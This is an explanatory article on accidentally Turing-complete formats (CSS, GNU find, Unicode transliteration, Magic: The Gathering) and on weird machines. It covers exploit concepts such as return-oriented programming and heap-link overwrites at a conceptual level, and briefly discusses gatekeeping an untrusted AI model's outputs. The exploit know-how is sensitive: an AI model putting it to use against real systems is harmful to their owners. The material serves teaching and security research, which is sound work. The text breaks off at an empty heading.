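# Accidental Turing completeness and weird machines in restricted formats

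## Formats, interpreters and Turing completeness

Cascading Style Sheets (CSS) is the language web designers use to set a page's colours, fonts and layout. In *x86CSS* (2026), Lyra Rebane presented a stylesheet that needs no JavaScript to run C programs compiled to machine code for Intel's 8086 processor.

Computer scientists call a system accidentally Turing-complete when its designers meant it to describe, copy or display data, but it can carry out any computation. The online catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists many cases, including PowerPoint animations, the card game Magic: the Gathering and the processor instruction that copies data from one place to another. It explains that universality arises easily and that building a useful system without it is hard. This matters for security because people open files from strangers assuming that a picture or a document can do less than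 a program. A related idea is the weird machine, an unintended computer that someone programs by sending crafted input to a system.

### Languages and the programs that read them

A formal language is a set of strings whose symbols come from an alphabet. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith) defines an alphabet as any non-empty finite set of symbols. For computer files, the alphabet is usually the 256 possible values of a byte. The set of all valid JPEG images is a formal language, and so is the set of all correctly bracketed sums.

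A recognizer is a program that only decides whether a string belongs to a given language. It always stops and outputs yes or no. (Textbooks often call this a decider and keep "recognizer" for a machine that may run forever on a string outside the language.) A parser also works out the string's structure, usually as a tree. In the tree for 2+3×4, the product is a branch of the sum. An interpreter then acts on the structure, as when a calculator returns 14 or a browser draws a page.

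Lucas and colleagues use a toy format in which a number gives the count of letters that follow, so "3aaa" is valid and "2aaa" is not. A program that reads this format typically contains a loop, and the file's author, not the program's, decides how many times it runs. Richer formats let the file's author control other operations. A PDF file contains a table of positions that the reading program jumps to. Other formats have conditions, which make the program choose between two actions, or definitions, which make it store something and fetch it later. Across these formats, the file's author can control loops, jumps, choices and storage, as a programmer does on a processor.

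The slides *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* summarize this as "Every input is a program." In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues describe an exploit as a program in the form of crafted input, which runs on whatever the target's input-handling code makes available, including its bugs. This view motivates language-theoretic security (LangSec), in which programmers treat valid input as a formal language and recognize it fully before use. LANGSEC's *Language-theoretic Security* sets out the approach.

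### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into four classes of increasing power. Each class matches a kind of machine, and the machines differ in how much memory they have and how they may use it.

Regular languages are the weakest. One example is the set of strings that contain any number of a's and nothing else. A regular language is recognized by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads one symbol at a time, looks up the next state in a table, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Web addresses form a regular language, according to Lucas and colleagues, though the expression that describes them is so unwieldy that people usually have a program write it.

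A finite automaton cannot check whether arbitrarily deep nested brackets match. One with 100 states, for example, must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets between 0 and 100, because there are 101 such numbers. If the two numbers are 30 and 70, an automaton that accepts 30 opening brackets followed by 30 closing ones also accepts 70 followed by 30, which is wrong. Adding a stack, a pile of symbols on which the machine can reach only the top, solves this problem. The machine adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Machines with a stack recognize the context-free languages, which include JSON, the text format in which many web services exchange data.

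A machine with a stack cannot recognize the language of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, such as "aabbcc". It can push the a's onto the stack and remove one for each b, but then nothing remains to compare with the c's. This language is context-sensitive. A machine with writable memory proportional to the length of the input can recognize it by going back and forth, crossing off one a, one b and one c on each pass. Length fields like the one in "3aaa" are also beyond context-free grammars, and they appear in most network protocols, including HTTP/1.1, which carries web pages.

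The recursively enumerable languages are at the top and need a Turing machine. One of them is the set of all programs that eventually stop. Running a program until it stops confirms that it belongs to the set. If the program never stops, this test never finishes, so the language has no recognizer in the strict sense. Many other languages at this level do have one.

A machine from a lower level cannot recognize a language that belongs strictly to a higher one, but developers often try to use one that way. Sassaman and colleagues attribute the success of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into input such as a web form, partly to this mistake. Developers screened the input with regular expressions, a notation for regular languages, but SQL is not regular. Languages at higher levels can also take longer to recognize. Lucas and colleagues give a time proportional to the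 input's length for deterministic context-free languages, where the parser never has more than one possible next step. The time rises to the cube of the length for context-free languages in general and becomes exponential for context-sensitive ones.

The hierarchy is an idealization. A 32-bit length field cannot specify more than about four billion bytes, so most practical formats contain only finitely many strings, and every finite language is regular. In principle a lookup table could recognize such a format, but it would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe, as Lucas and colleagues remark, so engineers classify formats as if these limits did not exist.

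### Turing machines

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an endless tape that it can read and write. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that such a machine cannot carry out.

Alan Turing, who described these machines in the 1930s, also showed that one of them, the universal machine, can simulate any other. Its tape holds the other machine's rule table, written as a string, together with that machine's input. The universal machine applies the rules one after another, so part of its input is literally a program.

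A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can simulate any Turing machine, given unbounded memory and time. No physical device has either, so the term describes what a system's rules would permit if the memory limit were lifted. Rebane's stylesheet has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default and a laptop has billions of bytes, but both are strictly finite automata with an enormous number of states.

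### What no checker can decide

The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program P and any input x and always reports correctly whether P stops on x. Turing proved that no such program exists. If one did, called H, it would be easy to write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it stops if H reports that it runs forever and runs forever if H reports that it stops, so H is wrong in both cases.

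So no checker can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether it finishes. A checker can still prove that some programs finish, or cut a program off after a million steps. But even a short program can be hard to analyze. One example starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. As of 2026, nobody has proved that this program finishes for every starting number.

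Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program has the property. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Printing the word DELETE is such a property. Given any program P and input x, one can write a new program that runs P on x with its output suppressed and then prints DELETE. The new program prints the word exactly when P halts on x, so a method for deciding the property would also decide the halting problem. A simple search can determine whether the word DELETE occurs in a program's text, because that property is not semantic.

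A checker for a Turing-complete language must therefore reject some harmless programs, accept some harmful ones, or sometimes fail to answer. A verifier takes the first option: it checks untrusted code before it runs and rejects whatever it cannot show to be safe. Its key property is soundness, which means that every program it accepts is safe in the stated sense. Rice's theorem allows a sound verifier, but implies that one which always answers will reject some safe programs.

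It is easy to decide whether a SQL query is grammatical, but impossible in general to decide what a recursive query will compute. The security literature sometimes conflates these two kinds of checking. Sassaman and colleagues write that SQL became Turing-complete when it gained a clause for recursive queries, and that validating it is hopeless because recognizing such a language is undecidable. Yet the same four researchers, with Michael Locasto, note in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011) that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all parse SQL with deterministic context-free grammars. Lucas and colleagues correctly separate the two checks when they discuss PDF, which can contain JavaScript. Checking the grammar of the embedded script is feasible, but checking that the script runs without error is undecidable.

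### Total and finite-state languages

Designers can escape some of these limits by making the language weaker. In a total language, every program terminates. The usual method is to restrict recursion so that a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its argument. For example, a function can process the first item of a list and then call itself on the rest. Every function must also return a result for everything in its domain, so the designer has to decide what division by zero returns. These restrictions exclude some programs that would have terminated, because no workable set of restrictions allows exactly the programs that terminate.

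*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists other properties that people may be able to prove about programs in a language that is not Turing-complete, such as a bound on resources or the equivalence of two implementations. Totality alone does not guarantee that either can be proved. For example, a program can take a number n, simulate a fixed Turing machine for n steps, and output 1 if the machine has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always terminates, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n is equivalent to deciding whether the Turing machine halts.

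A finite-state language is much easier to analyse. A checker can visit every state that the automaton can reach, and it can decide whether two automata accept the same strings. Deciding equivalence matters for parser differentials, in which two programs interpret the same input differently. A virus scanner, for instance, may pass a file that the application behind it interprets as something else. Equivalence stays decidable up to the deterministic context-free languages, as Lucas and colleagues report, and becomes undecidable for context-free languages in general. A grammar that allows fast parsing can still be hard to analyse. Programs can parse input in linear time with parsing expression grammars, a notation from 2004, but no algorithm can decide for every such grammar whether it accepts at least one string.

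### Generator, gatekeeper, consumer

Restricted languages are most useful when a generator's output must pass through a gatekeeper before it reaches a consumer. The generator is whatever produces the output, such as a person, a search procedure or an AI model, and nobody has to trust it. The gatekeeper is a trusted checker that passes on only the strings it can show to be acceptable. The consumer is the program or device that acts on them. Some AI safety researchers favour this arrangement because people cannot yet inspect a large model well enough to predict what it will output, but they can require each output to be in a language simple enough to check. Checking an output can also take less computation than producing it. For context-free grammars, Lucas and colleagues give cubic time for finding a parse and linear time for verifying a supplied one. The arrangement depends on the gatekeeper's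 rules covering everything the consumer does with an output, and accidental Turing completeness is one way that assumption fails.

### Computing, harming and exhausting

Whether a format can compute anything, whether it can do harm and whether it can use up resources are separate questions. A Turing-complete image format can perform any computation and still affect only the colours of some pixels. Harm depends on what the program that reads the input is allowed to do. A one-byte message that opens a valve can do harm with almost no computation. According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a failed draft of the SVG image standard would have let a picture open raw network connections, which would have been dangerous even in a format without loops. Computing power does make an existing flaw easier to exploit, because an attacker who can run a program inside the target can calculate the next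 step there instead of guessing from outside.

The same catalogue records that afl, a tool that tests programs by feeding them mutated input, found a way to send OpenBSD's document formatter roff into an endless loop through roff's rules for substituting text. A total language would rule out the endless loop, but not a program that runs for a thousand years before stopping. Metering limits resource use more directly. The consumer counts each step or byte and stops when the count reaches a fixed limit. This also works on Turing-complete languages, since the consumer does not need to predict whether the program would ever finish.

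## How a format is proved Turing-complete, and which proofs count

People prove that a format is Turing-complete by making it simulate a machine already known to be universal. The author first encodes every configuration of that machine as a state of the format, such as a string, a tree of folders or a table of playing cards. The author then shows that whenever the machine takes a step, the format moves to the state that encodes the machine's next configuration. The format must also stop, or reach some recognizable state, exactly when the machine stops. If a stylesheet can simulate a second system, and that system can simulate every Turing machine, the stylesheet can too. Authors therefore rarely build an arbitrary Turing machine directly, and instead choose a simpler universal system whose steps resemble something the format already does.

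### Tag systems, counter machines and Rule 110

Many proofs use a 2-tag system, a kind of string-rewriting system that goes back to Emil Post's work of 1943. A table lists one string for each letter of the system's alphabet. At each step, the system deletes the first two letters of the current word and adds the string listed for the first of them to the end. It stops when fewer than two letters remain, and in some versions also when a halting letter comes first. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky proved in 1964 that 2-tag systems can simulate any Turing machine.

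A two-counter machine stores only two whole numbers. Its instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction, or jump only if a counter is zero. The counters can grow without limit, so they can encode a Turing machine's whole tape. Reading the symbols to the left of the head as binary digits gives one number, m, and the symbols to the right give another, n. Moving the head amounts to doubling one number and halving the other. Minsky packed such numbers into a single counter as exponents of different primes, for example 2^m × 3^n, and used the other counter for working space. Adding one to m means doubling the packed number, which the machine does by repeatedly subtracting one from the first counter and adding two to the second. This is extremely slow, but universality doesn't depend on speed.

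Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to their neighbours. A 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 stays as it is unless both neighbours are 1, in which case it becomes 0. A single 1 among zeros grows into 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal. As the web page *Rule 110* explains, he used collisions between gliders, which are patterns that travel along the row, to build a cyclic tag system, a relative of the 2-tag system.

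Rule 110 is popular with hobbyists because its table has only eight entries. But the proof that it is Turing-complete requires a row of infinitely many cells that start in a mostly repeating pattern, a condition the Mastodon account 11011110 (2026) raised against several demonstrations. A grid of 100 cells that follows Rule 110 correctly is still a finite machine.

The choice of target usually follows from the format. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* treats search-and-replace features as a hint that a tag system is possible and describes the substitution rules in fonts as suspiciously close to one. Anything that changes according to its neighbours, like a pixel or a spreadsheet cell, suggests a cellular automaton.

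### A worked example: Unicode's transliteration rules

Unicode is the standard for representing the world's scripts on computers. Its core algorithms are deliberately bounded so that tasks such as sorting or changing case always finish. Seriot (2026), in *Unicode's Transliteration Rules Are Turing-Complete*, found an exception in the transliteration rules of UTS #35, a companion standard. These rules convert text from one script to another or simplify it, for instance by turning "é" into "e".

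The software moves a cursor through the text and applies an ordered list of search-and-replace rules. A vertical bar in a replacement places the cursor at that point in the new text, so that further rules can act on the replacement text. The rules that turn Latin letters into Japanese katakana rely on this. For example, one rule changes c to s before i or e and moves the cursor back, so that the rules for s then apply.

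Seriot used this feature to run a 2-tag system by the mathematician Liesbeth De Mol. Its table is a → bc, b → a, c → aaa, and it computes the steps of the halving and tripling procedure described earlier, which is named after Lothar Collatz. A word of n a's represents the number n. Because 3n + 1 is even whenever n is odd, the system goes straight from an odd n to (3n + 1)/2. Seriot writes one rule for each letter. The rule for a is:

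```
M a [abc] ([abc]*) > | M $1 b c ;
```

M marks the front of the word. The rule matches M, an a, any one letter, and everything after that, which it stores as `$1`. It replaces all of this with M, the stored text and bc. This removes two letters from the front of the word and adds two to the end, which is one step of the tag system. The bar puts the cursor before M so the next step can begin. The rules for b and c work the same way, but the b rule appends a and the c rule appends aaa.

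The number 3 is written Maaa. The rule for a deletes two a's, keeps the third and appends bc, giving Mabc. The word still begins with a, so the same rule deletes ab, keeps c and appends bc, giving Mcbc. The rule for c then deletes cb, keeps c and appends aaa, giving Mcaaa. Applied again, it deletes ca, keeps aa and appends aaa, giving Maaaaa, or 5, which equals (3 × 3 + 1)/2.

With an even number such as 4, by contrast, the rule for a uses up the a's in pairs, producing Maabc and then Mbcbc. The rule for b then replaces each bc with a single a, giving Mbca and then Maa, which represents 2. With an odd number, one a is left over and is deleted along with the next b, so the system from then on reads c's instead of b's. Whether the count is odd or even therefore determines which letters the system reads next. Universal tag systems use the same effect to identify the symbol under a Turing machine's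 head.

The full run from 3 passes through 5, 8, 4 and 2 and reaches 1 after 24 rewrites. It stops there because every rule needs at least two letters after the marker.

The construction used for Collatz works for any 2-tag system. For each letter x, one writes a rule that deletes two letters and appends the string listed for x. There is only one marker, and the letter after it selects the rule, so two rules can never apply at once. A universal 2-tag system therefore gives a fixed file of rules that can simulate any Turing machine, with the machine and its input encoded in the starting word. So no program can decide, for every rule file and every text, whether the conversion ends.

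The specification does not limit the number of rewrites, but many operating systems, browsers and databases apply the rules with the ICU library, which stops each call after 16 rewrites per UTF-16 code unit (16 bits of stored text) in the input. Maaa has four units, which allows 64 rewrites, more than enough for the run from 3. A run from 27 has a limit of 448, and the call ends between the seventh new value, 161, and the eighth, 242. A program can resume the computation by calling ICU again on the unfinished text, since every rewrite leaves a complete tag-system word. Seriot also names two reimplementations that support the movable cursor without the limit, ICU4X's experimental transliterator and Twitter's twitter-cldr.

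So the specified language is universal, but a single call to ICU is not. Either way, ordinary text doesn't become executable. The danger comes from accepting a rule file from a stranger, which Seriot compares to accepting an untrusted program.

### What a proof has to show

The ICU limit illustrates a general difficulty. Every real system is finite, so whether one counts as Turing-complete depends on which limits belong to its rules and which to the equipment running it. A full disk is a limit of the equipment, but a rule that permits only 1,000 cells is part of the system and still applies however much storage is added. The line can be hard to draw. In *CSS3 proven to be turing complete*, the computer science students Eli and Jonas point out that the programming language C, without input or output, is not Turing-complete on a strict reading. Each C implementation must fix the length of a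 pointer, the number that identifies a place in memory, and this limits the memory a program can use. Most people still call C Turing-complete, on the understanding that pointers could be longer.

The rules must also stay the same when the data grows. If each input size needs its own set of rules, the result is a collection of finite machines, none of which is universal.

The number of steps needs the same scrutiny as memory. Seriot also wrote Rule 110 as 14 transliteration rules, but each generation uses up one letter of "fuel" that the user supplied at the start. The run therefore always ends, and the user must know in advance how long it should last. Seriot presents this version as a demonstration for that reason and bases the proof on tag systems alone.

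A proof can also fail because the encoding does the computation. If a program were encoded as 1 when it eventually stops and 0 when it never does, a device that merely copies its input would appear to solve the halting problem. Requiring the encoding procedure to always finish excludes this case, but that is too weak when the starting tape may be infinite. The procedure could run the program and write each successive configuration further along the tape, so that every cell takes only finite time to fill in. A finite automaton that moved right until it found a halting mark would then count as a universal computer.

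Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 2002 that a certain Turing machine with two states and three symbols was universal, and in 2007 he offered $25,000 for an answer. Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, won the prize that October with a proof that uses an infinite starting tape that never settles into a repeating pattern. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that similar reasoning would make a linear bounded automaton universal. Such an automaton has memory limited to the length of its input and is known not to be universal. Smith replied that someone would have to restart the automaton by hand, whereas Wolfram's machine continued by itself.

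People agreed on the two-state machine's rules but disagreed about how much structure a starting tape may contain before the computation should be attributed to the tape instead of the machine. Smith's proof establishes universality under a broad definition that accepts a starting tape written by a sufficiently weak procedure, but not under the traditional definition, which requires all but finitely many cells to be blank. Cook's proof for Rule 110 also needs an infinite starting row, but outside a finite stretch that row repeats the same patterns forever, so it can't contain a growing record of the computation.

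Finally, a proof should specify its clock, meaning whatever makes the system take the next step. Without that requirement, almost anything qualifies. *CSS is Turing Complete*, a code repository from after October 2022, rejects earlier proofs for CSS, arguing that paper and pencil, or a desert full of rocks, would be Turing-complete if a person were allowed to carry out the steps.

### GNU find and mkdir

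The Unix command `find` searches a directory tree for files that meet given conditions and can run another command on each match. `mkdir` creates a directory. In 2024 Keigo Oka published a blog post, *find + mkdir is Turing complete*, whose first version relied on Rule 110. According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, the row in that version had a width fixed in advance. After a reader pointed out an error, Oka conceded on 2 August that the construction could not handle an unbounded number of iterations and replaced Rule 110 with a tag system.

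*Turing Completeness of GNU find* (Oka, 2026) gives the finished proof. Its loop works because `find` visits a directory before reading the directory's contents. If `find` runs `mkdir` during the visit to create a subdirectory, it then finds and visits the new directory and runs `mkdir` again, so the tree gets deeper indefinitely.

To turn the loop into a computer, Oka writes each word of a 2-tag system as a path, with one nested directory per letter. For example, the path `_/b/a/a/_` holds the word baa between two separators. If the system's table lists cca for b, the next word is acca, and the path grows to `_/b/a/a/_/a/c/c/a/_`. Old words stay in place, so the path records the complete history of the computation.

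`find` does the copying one letter at a time. It uses a search pattern with a back-reference, which requires one part of a text to repeat an earlier part, to determine how much of the old word the new one already contains and which letter comes next. It then runs `mkdir` to add that letter. Once the copy is complete, `find` uses another pattern to check the first letter of the old word and adds the string that the table lists for it.

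This version meets the conditions that its predecessor failed. Oka assumes unlimited disk space and path length, but keeps the usual limit of about 255 bytes on a single name. Two-letter names are enough, because De Mol's universal 2-tag system has 576 symbols and there are 676 pairs of lowercase letters. Linux typically rejects paths over 4,096 bytes when a command receives them. Oka avoids this limit by having `find` run `mkdir` from the directory that contains the current match, which keeps the argument short.

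`find`'s own search drives each step of the computation, without a person or script intervening. In the published version, Oka also requires every command to be fully written before the first one runs, so that nobody can read an intermediate result and adjust the next command. Translating the input into directory names takes only a finite-state transducer, a finite automaton that writes output as it reads, which is too weak to do the universal machine's computation itself.

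The same paper shows that `find` doesn't need `mkdir` from version 4.9.0 (2022) onward, because it can read its list of starting points from a file. If the file names the current directory n times, `find` performs an action n times, so the file serves as a counter with value n. The main loop works by adding a line to such a file while `find` is still reading it. Two more files serve as the counters of a two-counter machine. Setting them up takes a very long command, because it contains one add-one expression for each unit of the starting values, and Minsky's way of packing a tape into a counter produces enormous numbers. The translation still always finishes, so the command's length doesn't affect the result.

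In a third construction, Oka does not use back-references. The names of the separator directories are made of punctuation that acts as pattern syntax, so when `find` inserts the current path into a search pattern, the path becomes a pattern that matches only the letters copied so far. The system is still universal without this powerful feature because text from the file system can still enter a pattern.

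All three results concern GNU's implementation. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, doesn't specify whether `find` notices directories that appear during a search, and Oka lists whether `find` is Turing-complete under the standard as unresolved. Seriot's proof, by contrast, holds for the specification, while the main implementation imposes a limit. A claim that `find` or Unicode is Turing-complete is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it is about the specification or an implementation.

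### CSS

For CSS, the difficulties were the size of the rules and what would advance the computation from step to step. In early 2011 Eli Fox-Epstein showed Rule 110 running in HTML and CSS at a programmers' meeting. His demonstration soon became the standard proof that CSS is Turing-complete, though apparently he had never claimed that himself. It used a 10 by 10 grid of checkboxes. CSS rules coloured each cell according to its three neighbours in the row above, which in a grid ten wide are the boxes 9, 10 and 11 places earlier. The user clicked through the cells to fill in the next row.

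Jonas objected to the proof in *Duty calls* because the CSS rules count positions, so a grid of eleven columns needs different rules from a grid of ten. No finite set of these rules works for grids of every width. Fox-Epstein persuaded him that a fixed sequence of clicks and key presses is only a crank, because a mechanical device could perform it without any information about the computation.

Fox-Epstein then repaired the demonstration. The new version uses links within the page to mark which cell to update next, so the same CSS works for any number of columns. Eli and Jonas assume that the server can keep sending HTML forever, which would act as new tape. They call CSS universal if it is granted the crank and this endless page. The proof needs the endless page because it needs an endless row of cells. *Duty calls* explains Rule 110 by joining the ends of the row into a circle, but a circle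 of n cells has only 2^n possible patterns and must eventually repeat itself.

The clock took longer to remove. A CSS variable cannot depend on its own previous value, because browsers treat a circular definition as invalid. In 2023, Ori found a way around this in *Expert CSS*, using the fact that a paused CSS animation keeps the value it last computed. One animation captures a value and another carries it back to the start, and the two never run at once. Four invisible elements control the timing. When the mouse pointer rests on one, the next expands to cover it, which puts the pointer on that next element. The user only has to leave the pointer in place.

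The repository *CSS is Turing Complete* similarly has a user leave the pointer on a box while the computation proceeds by itself. It claims to settle the question "with no caveats", but its example is a two-state, two-symbol machine that writes four 1s and halts, and no machine that small is universal. The repository leaves machines with more states to future work.

Rebane's x86CSS of February 2026 also works without the pointer. A repeating animation counts from 0 to 3. At each count, style queries, a newer CSS feature that applies rules according to a variable's value, start and pause other animations. In her talk *Putting the C in CSS Crimes*, Rebane describes passing a value from one variable to a second, then to a third, and back to the first with an operation applied. This replaces Ori's four elements. The web page includes a script that provides a faster and steadier clock, but the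 processor also runs with scripts turned off. It runs at about 5 steps per second, compared with 5 million for the original 8086, and works only in Chromium-based browsers.

x86CSS settles the matter of the clock but brings back the older problem of size. Every memory location is a separate CSS variable, and the function that reads memory has a branch for each one. Anyone who wants more than the default 1.5 kilobytes must generate a longer stylesheet, just as the 2011 grid needed new rules for an extra column. Fox-Epstein's repaired version has unlimited memory and a human crank, while Rebane's has its own clock and limited memory. None of these demonstrations has both, although x86CSS is by far the more useful computer.

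Browser developers had wanted to avoid this outcome. *Duty calls* recounts a discussion of a proposed selector that would let a rule depend on elements later in the page. A developer of the WebKit engine opposed it, partly because a Turing-complete CSS would bring loops and endless redrawing. Browsers have since added conditions and custom functions to CSS, and x86CSS uses both.

### Magic: The Gathering and PowerPoint

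A card game advances only when its players act, so they might be able to interfere with the computation. Churchill's 2012 version of a computer in *Magic: The Gathering* used cards whose effects a player "may" apply, and a player who declined could stop or change the computation. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) constructs a two-player game that uses only mandatory effects, so neither player has any choices left.

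A game of Magic: The Gathering can be set up to run Yurii Rogozhin's universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols. Creatures form the tape, and a creature dies when its toughness reaches zero. The creature under the machine's head has power and toughness 2, its neighbours have 3, the next ones 4, and so on. A creature's colour shows which side of the head it is on, and its type, from Aetherborn to Sliver, gives the symbol.

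At each step the rules force one player to cast a card that reduces every creature's toughness by 2, which kills only the creature under the head. The machine's table is 36 cards that create a new creature when one dies. Other cards have changed the wording of these 36, so that one of them creates a white Sliver when an Aetherborn dies. That card stands for the instruction "in the first state, on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". More forced cards then enlarge the creatures on one side and shrink those on the other, which shifts the tape. If the head runs past the last creature, end markers create a new blank cell, so the rules don't limit the tape's length.

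If the machine halts, the first player wins. If it never halts, the game loops forever, which is a draw under the official rules. Since no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, no program can determine the outcome of every such game, even though the players have no choices to make. Churchill and colleagues give a 60-card deck, legal in a tournament format, that can set up the machine on the first turn.

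Some cards ask the players to name a number, and in one situation the player who names the larger number wins immediately. If players may describe numbers in any way they like, working out which is larger can be uncomputable, so the proof requires ordinary binary notation.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* places Magic among its less satisfying examples, together with CSS and PowerPoint, because people have to advance the computation. This objection is weaker for Magic, because players normally carry out a card game's rules and the proof leaves them nothing to decide, whereas a browser normally lays out a page without help. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) gives the players choices again, lets them enter whole numbers into the machine, and has the machine search for a solution to an equation that contains those numbers. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) claims Turing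 completeness for a newer card game and cites Rogozhin's small machines.

PowerPoint looks similar but does not meet the memory requirement. In 2017 Tom Wildenhain presented a Turing machine made entirely of slide animations at SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017) describes it as driven by punch cards and very slow. The user advances it one step at a time by clicking the only active trigger. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024) counts 1,600 animations and 700 shapes. The animations move and reveal shapes that are already in the file, so a longer tape requires a larger presentation. Slides can therefore carry out the steps of a Turing machine, but only on a tape of fixed length.

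### JPEG XL and spreadsheets

The image format JPEG XL includes compression features that predict pixels from their neighbours, and these can run Rule 110 in a file of 50 bytes. Each row of pixels is one generation, and the decoder advances the computation as it produces each row. According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, the format appears to divide images into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side so that several processors can decode them at once. A computation confined to one square has at most 1,024 cells and 1,024 generations, so this mechanism is not universal.

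A spreadsheet can do the same. With a row of zeros and ones in row 1, the formula `=IF(B1=0,C1,1-A1*C1)` in cell B2 computes one cell of the next Rule 110 generation, and copying it across and down fills in more cells and generations. The number of generations depends on how far down someone copies the formula. Excel normally rejects a formula that depends on its own result, and the optional setting that allows this repeats the calculation only a set number of times. Old Dominion University's *Turing Completeness* states that Excel's formula language "can be argued" to be Turing-complete even without macros, which are scripts attached to a spreadsheet. For formulas that refer only to other cells, the argument holds only if somebody keeps extending the sheet.

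Microsoft changed this with LAMBDA, which it announced in December 2020. LAMBDA lets a user define a function inside a formula and give it a name, and the function can call itself. One formula can now repeat a step until some condition holds, without a separate cell for each repetition. Excel returns an error if the calls nest too deeply. As with ICU, the language is universal if one ignores the product's limits, but every actual calculation ends.

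With disks, time and table space assumed unlimited, the systems compare as follows.

| System | What it simulates | Clock | Memory bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTS #35 transliteration rules | Any 2-tag system | The rule engine | None in the specification | Universal as specified; a single ICU call is not |
| GNU find with mkdir | 576-symbol universal 2-tag system | find's own search | None | Universal |
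| GNU find alone, from 4.9.0 | Two-counter machines | find reading a file that it extends | None | Universal |
| CSS, 2011 original | Rule 110 on a 10 by 10 grid | User's clicks and keys | Columns fixed by the stylesheet | Finite |
| CSS, repaired version | Rule 110 | Fixed sequence of clicks and keys | None if the HTML never ends | Universal if a human crank is allowed |
| x86CSS | Intel 8086 processor | CSS animation | 1.5 kB by default, fixed by the stylesheet | Finite |
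| Magic: The Gathering | Rogozhin's 2-state, 18-symbol machine | Players making forced moves | None | Universal |
| PowerPoint | A Turing machine | User's clicks | Shapes in the file | Finite |
| JPEG XL | Rule 110 | The decoder | 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | Finite |
| Excel cell formulas without LAMBDA | Rule 110 | Recalculation | Cells that hold formulas | Finite |
| Excel with LAMBDA | Recursive functions | Recalculation | Limit on nested calls | Universal if the limit is lifted |
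| Wolfram's 2-state, 3-symbol machine | Cyclic tag systems | The machine itself | None, but the starting tape is infinite | Depends on which starting tapes are allowed |

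## What a weird machine is and when it can be proved harmless

Stylesheets and card games compute by following their own rules. Attackers more often start from a bug, and they can build a computer on that too. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes a working exploit as a program for a weird machine and as proof that the machine exists. Similarly, a working tag system written in Unicode's transliteration rules proves that the rules can simulate a tag system. Proving that no exploit exists is much harder, because it means ruling out every program the machine could run.

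### Exploits as programs

When a program calls a function, it stores a return address on the stack, a region of working memory. This address tells the processor where to continue after the function finishes. If the function copies input into a fixed space on the stack without checking its length, a long input overwrites the return address. In early exploits, attackers put processor instructions in the input and made the return address point to them. Bratus and colleagues observe that even these attacks used two pieces of the target's code: the loop that copied the input and the instruction that jumped to the new address.

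Later attackers reused more existing code. In 1997 the hacker Solar Designer redirected the program into library code that starts a command shell, so the input no longer had to contain any instructions. In 2000 Tim Newsham chained several library calls together.

Return-oriented programming extends this to fragments of any code already in memory. The attacker looks for short runs of instructions that end with a return and writes their addresses onto the stack in order. Each return fetches the next address and jumps there, so the list of addresses is the program and the fragments are its instruction set. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a C program that repeats each line it receives and reserves 64 characters for it. A longer line can make this program open a command shell, although nothing in its source code does so.

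Some weird instructions come from ordinary bookkeeping code. One widely used memory allocator kept its free blocks in a linked list and stored the links between the blocks. A bug that wrote past the end of a block let an attacker change those links. When the program next released the damaged block, the allocator's own code copied four bytes chosen by the attacker to an address the attacker also chose. Exploit writers named this operation aa4bmo, for "almost arbitrary 4 bytes mirrored overwrite", and used it like an instruction in assembly language.

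### Two senses of the term

Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a talk in 2009. Many researchers use it loosely. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, apply it to any mixture of bugs or features that makes a program execute hostile input. Bratus, in *Adventures with weird machines thirty years after "Reflections on Trusting Trust"*, argues that a parser treats any sufficiently complex input much like bytecode, the instructions that a virtual machine runs. On this view, a weird machine doesn't require a bug. A processor that computes through its handling of page faults (failed memory accesses) is a weird machine even if it works exactly as its manual describes.

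In the strict sense, a weird machine must reach a state that has no meaning in the system's design. x86CSS does not qualify, because the browser only follows the rules of CSS. But the exploit that built a computer from operations in the JBIG2 image format began by corrupting memory, so it qualifies in both senses.

The strict definition comes from the security researcher Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake. Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) quote his early description of exploitation as setting up, instantiating and programming a weird machine. Dullien defined each part of that description in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

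### Dullien's definitions

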